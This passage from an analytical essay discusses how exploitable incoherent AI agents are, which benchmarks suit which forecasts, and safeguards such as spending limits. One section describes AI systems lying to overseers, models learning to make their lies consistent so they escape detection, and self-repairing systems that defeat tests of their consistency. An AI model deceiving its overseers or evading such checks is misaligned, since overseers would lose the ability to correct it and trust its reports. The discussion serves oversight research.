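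The two can overlap, because a trader can profit from an agent whose prices vary between sessions. But we can't tell from Hägele and colleagues' results how often this would work, since a trader can't necessarily profit from answers that vary. The results also don't measure whether an agent undoes its own work within a single run, which is how the hospital lost its money.

### Noticing the conflict in time

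A defender of Yudkowsky's thesis could reply that the hospital's agent is unrealistically stupid. A capable agent would notice that it was cancelling yesterday's order and placing it again, work out that the two rules conflict, and decide which one mattered more. If it stopped after the third cancellation, the loss would be $900 instead of $6,000. An agent that thought ahead might lose nothing. A capable agent could do this without having met the situation in training, as long as it had learned to reason about situations in general.

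This is a good reply for many cases, and there is some evidence for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, contradicted itself far less within one chat than between chats, so a model may well avoid a contradiction when both halves of it are in view. However, the reply assumes several things about the agent:

- It has both decisions in view. If one copy places orders and another cancels them, neither may see the circle.
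- The loss comes in small steps. Noticing the conflict after the first mistake is too late if that mistake empties the account.
- It knows what its owner wants. Someone still has to decide whether gloves at $15 a box are better than no gloves.
- It has permission to break a rule. An agent that can set its rules aside too easily creates a different danger.

The reply is weaker against an adversary. A flood brings two rules together regardless of how easily the agent will notice, but an adversary can try many situations and keep the ones in which the agent doesn't notice. The adversary can also spread the trades over several sessions or leave weeks between them.

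Longer reasoning may not solve the problem either. Hägele and colleagues found that giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly more consistent in most cases, but when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question, its errors were much less consistent. Averaging many answers reliably reduced the variance. But an agent usually can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo them and try again. Averaging also wouldn't remove a conflict that is the same in every answer.

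Researchers could test the reply directly by training agents on pairs of rules that never conflict in training, then putting the agents in situations where the rules do conflict. They could measure how much each agent loses before it stops, and whether more capable agents lose less. They should vary whether one copy makes both decisions, whether the agent can reverse its first mistake, and whether the situation arises at random or an adversary chooses it. They should also count how often an agent breaks a rule it should have followed, since an agent that ignored all its rules would never get stuck between two of them. If more capable agents lost less even in kinds of conflict that were absent from training, that would strongly support the reply. If they lost less only in familiar kinds, developers would have to find the other conflicts themselves or wait for them to arise.

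## Which benchmark suits which forecast

Different questions about what an AI agent will do require different benchmarks, meaning different sets of opponents or situations to test the agent against. Suppose a hospital manager is deciding whether to let an agent buy surgical gloves. It helps a little to know that no human has ever caught the agent contradicting itself, but the manager also needs to know what a dishonest supplier with its own AI system could do to the agent, and what the agent would do after a flood.

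### Five benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it measures | Forecast it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided humans | Errors that people can predict or exploit by themselves | What ordinary people will notice when they deal with the system | Machines, or people who use them, may still find flaws |
| Humans with AI tools | Errors that people can predict or exploit with particular tools | What customers, overseers and criminals could do this year | The result goes out of date as the tools improve |
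| The strongest exploiter now available | The largest loss that anyone can currently cause | What a well-funded enemy could do soon | It exaggerates everyday losses, and a failed attack may just have been a bad one |
| A stated exploiter class | The largest loss that an opponent can cause within stated limits | How the system will fare against any opponent within those limits | Real opponents may be outside the limits |
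| The counterparties and situations the system will meet | The average loss in normal use | What the system's mistakes will cost its owner over the coming months | The test may miss rare events and people who only attack later |

To test a system against unaided humans, researchers should have people write down the mistakes they expect it to make before it acts, because efficiency concerns errors that people can predict. Researchers can also collect actions that look wrong to people and check how many actually are wrong. A commenter beneath Arbital's article on efficiency guesses that when Google Maps seems to be doing something stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it is. When a top chess engine's move looks stupid to an ordinary player, the chance would be close to zero.

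Testers should also disguise what they are looking for. Psychologists can easily get people to state inconsistent preferences, especially, as Arbital notes, when they hide the three choices that form a circle among other questions. An AI system that sees those choices together may notice the circle and avoid it, but still give circular answers when the same choices are 50 questions apart.

Humans with AI tools can take the same tests, as long as the researchers record each person's tools and amount of practice. A second group without tools would show how much the tools helped. Both groups' results will also depend on whether they are allowed to study earlier attacks by machines, since that is how a Go expert learned to beat KataGo.

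Testing against the strongest available exploiter means hiring the best attackers, giving them copies of the system and plenty of computation, and paying them more for causing larger losses. Exploiters can't be ranked on a single scale of strength, so a good test would include several kinds, such as a fast automated search, a former employee of the developer and a professional negotiator.

To test against a stated class of exploiters, the testers set limits beforehand, such as 10,000 offers, public information, $5,000 of computation and no private copies. Occasionally they can find the largest possible loss by checking every strategy within the limits, as when a trader may combine only three contracts. Otherwise they have to rely on hired attackers who keep to the limits, and a better attacker might have caused a larger loss.

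The developers can test the system against the parties and situations it will actually meet by letting it trade with a small budget and checking the records. Suppose it makes 3,000 independent trades with no harmful contradictions. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the rate is probably lower. But this estimate applies only while later trades are like the earlier ones, and an adversary will choose different ones.

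### The case for judging coherence by human standards

The best defence of the human benchmark is that humans make the forecasts, and someone who can't identify a violation of coherence has no grounds for predicting a particular one. Suppose an AI negotiator must choose between two contracts, the first of which serves its goals better. A forecaster may suspect that the negotiator has some inconsistent preference, but unless they know which, they have no reason to expect it to choose the second contract. Their best guess is still that it will choose the first, as a coherent agent would.

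Another commenter beneath Arbital's article describes playing a trading game against people who seemed efficient relative to the commenter. The commenter thought the market might well be wrong and that they might win a bet, but expected to lose money on average by betting. Knowing that prices contain errors doesn't help a trader who can't tell which prices are too high.

The benchmark also discourages people from inventing convenient weaknesses. One commenter observes that an epistemically efficient agent would have overcome the usual failings of machines in films, such as not understanding love or self-sacrifice. A plan for controlling an advanced AI system shouldn't depend on such a weakness unless there is evidence that the system has it.

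According to another comment, a superintelligence would be efficient at every task because it is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors in its own estimates. But the definition doesn't guarantee that it predicts those errors better than another AI system could.

### Predicting that some flaw exists

The defence shows that we can't predict a particular flaw without being able to name it, but it doesn't show that we should expect no flaws. Arbital's discussion of markets includes a counterexample. Some investors sell options, which are contracts that let the buyer trade shares later at a price fixed now. The seller collects a fee and has to pay if the share price moves far enough. When someone makes steady money this way with a simple strategy, Arbital says the options will probably "blow up" sometimes and wipe out all the gains. We can advise the seller to keep money in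 reserve without knowing what will cause such a loss or when it will happen.

Software engineers can estimate the number of undiscovered faults in a program with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 faults and another, working separately, finds 30, of which 20 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 60. Together the teams have found 50 different faults, so about 10 remain, although nobody knows what they are.

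This estimate assumes all the faults are equally easy to find. If both teams tend to find the easy ones, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. It also leaves out faults that neither team could have found. Another 100 faults that only a much stronger searcher could detect would not change either list. So two teams of people looking for money pumps in an AI system could estimate how many flaws remain for people like them to find, but not how many a stronger exploiter could find.

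Past searches by machines give some idea of the latter. New adversaries beat all three of the defences that researchers tried for KataGo. Laplace's crude rule for small samples is to add one success and one failure to the record before calculating the rate. Three successes in three attempts then give (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or an 80% chance that a similar search would beat a fourth defence of the same kind. Three cases are very few, and they involved strategic weaknesses rather than incoherence, but we can make this forecast without knowing how the next attack would work.

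A defender of the human benchmark can reply that the record of today's systems is weak evidence about much more capable ones. This is a fair objection to using the 80% figure for a system that can learn from its own defeats. The forecaster should then choose a lower figure, and lower it again if serious searches keep failing, but would need a strong argument to lower it to zero.

Unknown flaws also affect some forecasts more than others. Suppose an agent deals in 100 goods and quotes a price for each that is either $1 above or $1 below the value it puts on that good in other conversations. The errors are random, so we can't tell whether any particular price is too high or too low. Customers who can't tell either will gain on some trades and lose on others, and the agent will roughly break even. But a trader who finds out which prices are too high and which are too low can buy the underpriced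 goods and sell the agent the overpriced ones, making $1 on each, so the agent loses $100 in total.

We can predict that an AI will lose to an exploiter without knowing which of its prices are wrong. The pricing errors cancel out when trades are random, but not when an exploiter chooses them. So even if our best guess about each separate decision is that the AI will act coherently, it may be a bad guess that the AI will lose nothing in total through incoherence.

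### Forecasts about customers and overseers

Expected-utility theory is usually a good guide to how a capable system will treat the people it deals with, if we know what the system is trying to achieve. For example, it will probably refuse to buy an item from a customer for more than it would pay elsewhere. If the customer can see that an action would be foolish, the system probably can too. A test against unaided humans supports forecasts like these, although more customers may soon have AI agents of their own.

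A forecast of the owner's yearly losses also has to include the few customers who look for flaws. Suppose a shop's agent serves 100,000 customers a year. Of these, 99,900 are honest, and 1 in 10,000 of them accidentally triggers a flaw that costs the shop $50. The other 100 search for flaws. Each has a 10% chance of finding one, and each who does takes $2,000 before the shop notices.

| Customers | Number | Chance that each causes a loss | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss |
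|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99,900 | 0.01% | $50 | about $500 |
| Searching for flaws | 100 | 10% | $2,000 | $20,000 |

One customer in a thousand causes over 97% of the expected loss. A shop that tested its agent on 1,000 typical conversations would probably see no losses and would set aside far too little money.

Human overseers might hope to use a system's inconsistencies to control it, or at least to catch it lying. The right benchmark for this is humans with an overseer's tools and access, not unaided humans. Overseers may be able to run thousands of copies, read every conversation and examine the model's internals, which a customer usually can't do. They also don't need to make money from an inconsistency. If they ask 1,000 separate copies why a test failed and get 12 incompatible stories, they know that at least some of the copies were wrong or lying.

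A perfectly coherent liar would tell every questioner the same false story, so inconsistency can help people oversee a system. But developers could easily lose this advantage by training the system on the cases in which overseers caught it. That training may teach the system to tell the truth or only to make its lies consistent, and overseers would see fewer contradictions either way. They would do better to keep some of their questions out of training and check the answers against facts they can verify themselves.

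In an Arbital article, Yudkowsky considers whether people could deliberately make an advanced system incoherent if this turned out to help with safety, and judges that it might be possible, though difficult. The developers would have to keep the training process from removing the flaw, and keep the system from removing it from itself or from any agents it builds. They would also leave a weakness that outsiders with the same access could exploit.

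Overseers can reasonably hope to catch today's models in contradictions, since they can question separate copies of a model that can't change itself. They shouldn't expect this to work on a system that knows how they test it and can repair itself. AI tools might help overseers find more contradictions, but only if the tools report what they find. A tool that runs on the same model as the system may miss the same contradictions the system does.

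### Forecasts about other AI systems and untested conditions

When two AI systems trade, each one's goals are still the best guide to what it will ask for. A system that buys electricity for a factory will look for a low price and a reliable supply whether or not it has hidden flaws. But the forecaster also needs to know how well each system can search for flaws in the other, which a test against humans doesn't measure. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw in the other that is worth $1 million:

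| What happens | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither finds a flaw | 81% | No transfer |
| Only the first finds one | 9% | The first gains $1 million from the second |
| Only the second finds one | 9% | The second gains $1 million from the first |
| Both find one | 1% | The gains cancel |

Each system's average gain is zero, as we would predict if we assumed both were coherent. But there is an 18% chance that one of the owners will lose $1 million, and an owner who could not survive such a loss needs to know that.

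The right benchmark depends on whether the systems are trading or fighting. If a flaw costs $3,000 to find and would bring in $2,000, no trader would look for it. An enemy might spend $3,000 to cause $2,000 of damage, or to disable the other side's purchasing system for a day. For ordinary trade, a sensible test would use an exploiter class whose search budget is no larger than the likely gain. For a conflict, the developers should use the strongest exploiter they can get, and assume that the enemy's may be stronger.

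A system's behavior is harder to forecast in conditions that nobody has tested, because no list of those conditions can be complete. The system may well handle a new situation sensibly if it can reason about what it is doing, sees all of its relevant decisions and has time to correct itself. The expected-utility model is then still a reasonable first guess. It is a worse guess for a system that relies on separate habits, like the hospital's agent with its stock and price rules, or for one whose first mistake would be irreversible.

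A strong exploiter can help here too, by searching for situations in which the system fails. But the developers can't tell from the search how often those situations will arise. An automated search might find 500 combinations of events that make the glove agent waste money, of which 499 would never occur in practice. The developers need to combine the search with other evidence, such as flood records, to decide which failures are likely or costly enough to fix.

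They can also prepare for failures that they haven't identified. A spending limit of $2,000 a day would have stopped the glove agent's first $15,000 order, whatever had caused it. The limit would also block a sensible emergency order until a person approved it. But people can know, without foreseeing the flood, that the limit keeps the agent from losing more than $2,000 of the hospital's money in a day.

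### Being better than people in every way

A commenter on Arbital's article takes efficiency relative to humans to mean being better than them in every way, and doubts that this is an important threshold. The commenter argues that neither the safety problem nor economic value changes in kind when a system becomes better at everything, and that this point is fundamental only to how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

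Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* holds that companies aren't epistemically efficient relative to humans, except perhaps the very few that run large internal prediction markets, and those only in narrow domains. A commenter accepts that companies may not be superintelligences by this standard, but thinks the comparison can still be useful. For example, a good method for making an organisation pursue the right values might also work for AI systems. The commenter also says that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and would be willing to assume, as a first step, only that it is efficient relative to an average college graduate.

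The reply gives several reasons to keep the concept. Efficiency is a very plausible result of enough cognitive power, and it distinguishes superintelligences from much weaker things such as companies. The concept also provides a quick answer to someone who says that a very capable AI would do X to achieve Y when a human can think of a better way. The reply concedes that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would support their conclusion. But it argues that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain isn't relevant, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

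Both sides have a point. Suppose an agent has 20 flaws that would each lose it the same amount if exploited. Humans can find three of them, and another AI system can find twelve, including those three. When the developers fix the three, the agent becomes efficient relative to humans, who can no longer predict a particular mistake. The reply is right that human forecasters should then stop making such predictions. But the other AI system can still use nine flaws, so the agent's possible losses to it have fallen by only a quarter. Fixing the third flaw reduced those losses no more than fixing either of the first two.

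The systems the commenter has in mind, which are better than people in some ways and worse in others, also need a separate forecast for each domain. An agent may set prices better than any human and still be easy to fool with a forged invoice. If people have found no errors in its prices, that is a reason to trust its prices, but not to let the agent approve payments.

### Why a verdict of coherence needs a date

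The incoherence that humans can exploit depends on their tools, and few people who want to take money from an AI system will choose to work without any. As tools do more of the work, the distinction between humans with AI tools and machine exploiters becomes less useful. If someone types "find a way to make money from this sales agent" and an AI system does the rest, the person contributes only a motive, an account and perhaps some money.

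Tools can also make a flaw worth exploiting by lowering the cost of finding it, even if nobody gets cleverer and the system and its flaw stay the same. Suppose finding a certain flaw takes $64,000 of computation and using it brings in $1,000. Nobody looking for profit would search for it. If the cost of the search halves every year, it falls to $1,000 after six years, and the search is profitable from then on. If the cost halves every four months, this takes two years.

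Anyone who calls a system coherent should give the date of the test and list the tools the testers had, so that readers can judge whether the result still applies. For example, an evaluator might report that in March, 20 professional traders found no sure profit above one cent per contract, given 40 hours each, a particular language model and permission to open new conversations. Without such details, the claim that "humans can't exploit this system" is too vague.

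Developers can use the new tools too, so a system may become less exploitable over time if they keep looking for flaws and fixing them. To check whether the repairs are keeping up, researchers could save a copy of last year's system and test both it and this year's system with both years' tools. If the new tools can exploit the old system but not the new one, the repairs have kept up with those tools. If they can exploit both, the new system may be no safer than the old one was a year ago, even if it passes every test the old one passed.

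Owners who can't update a system have a harder problem, because only the attackers improve. If a company builds a purchasing agent into equipment that will run for ten years, a test against this year's attack tools supports a forecast for perhaps the first year or two. After that, the company will need to test the agent again, lower its spending limit, or replace it.
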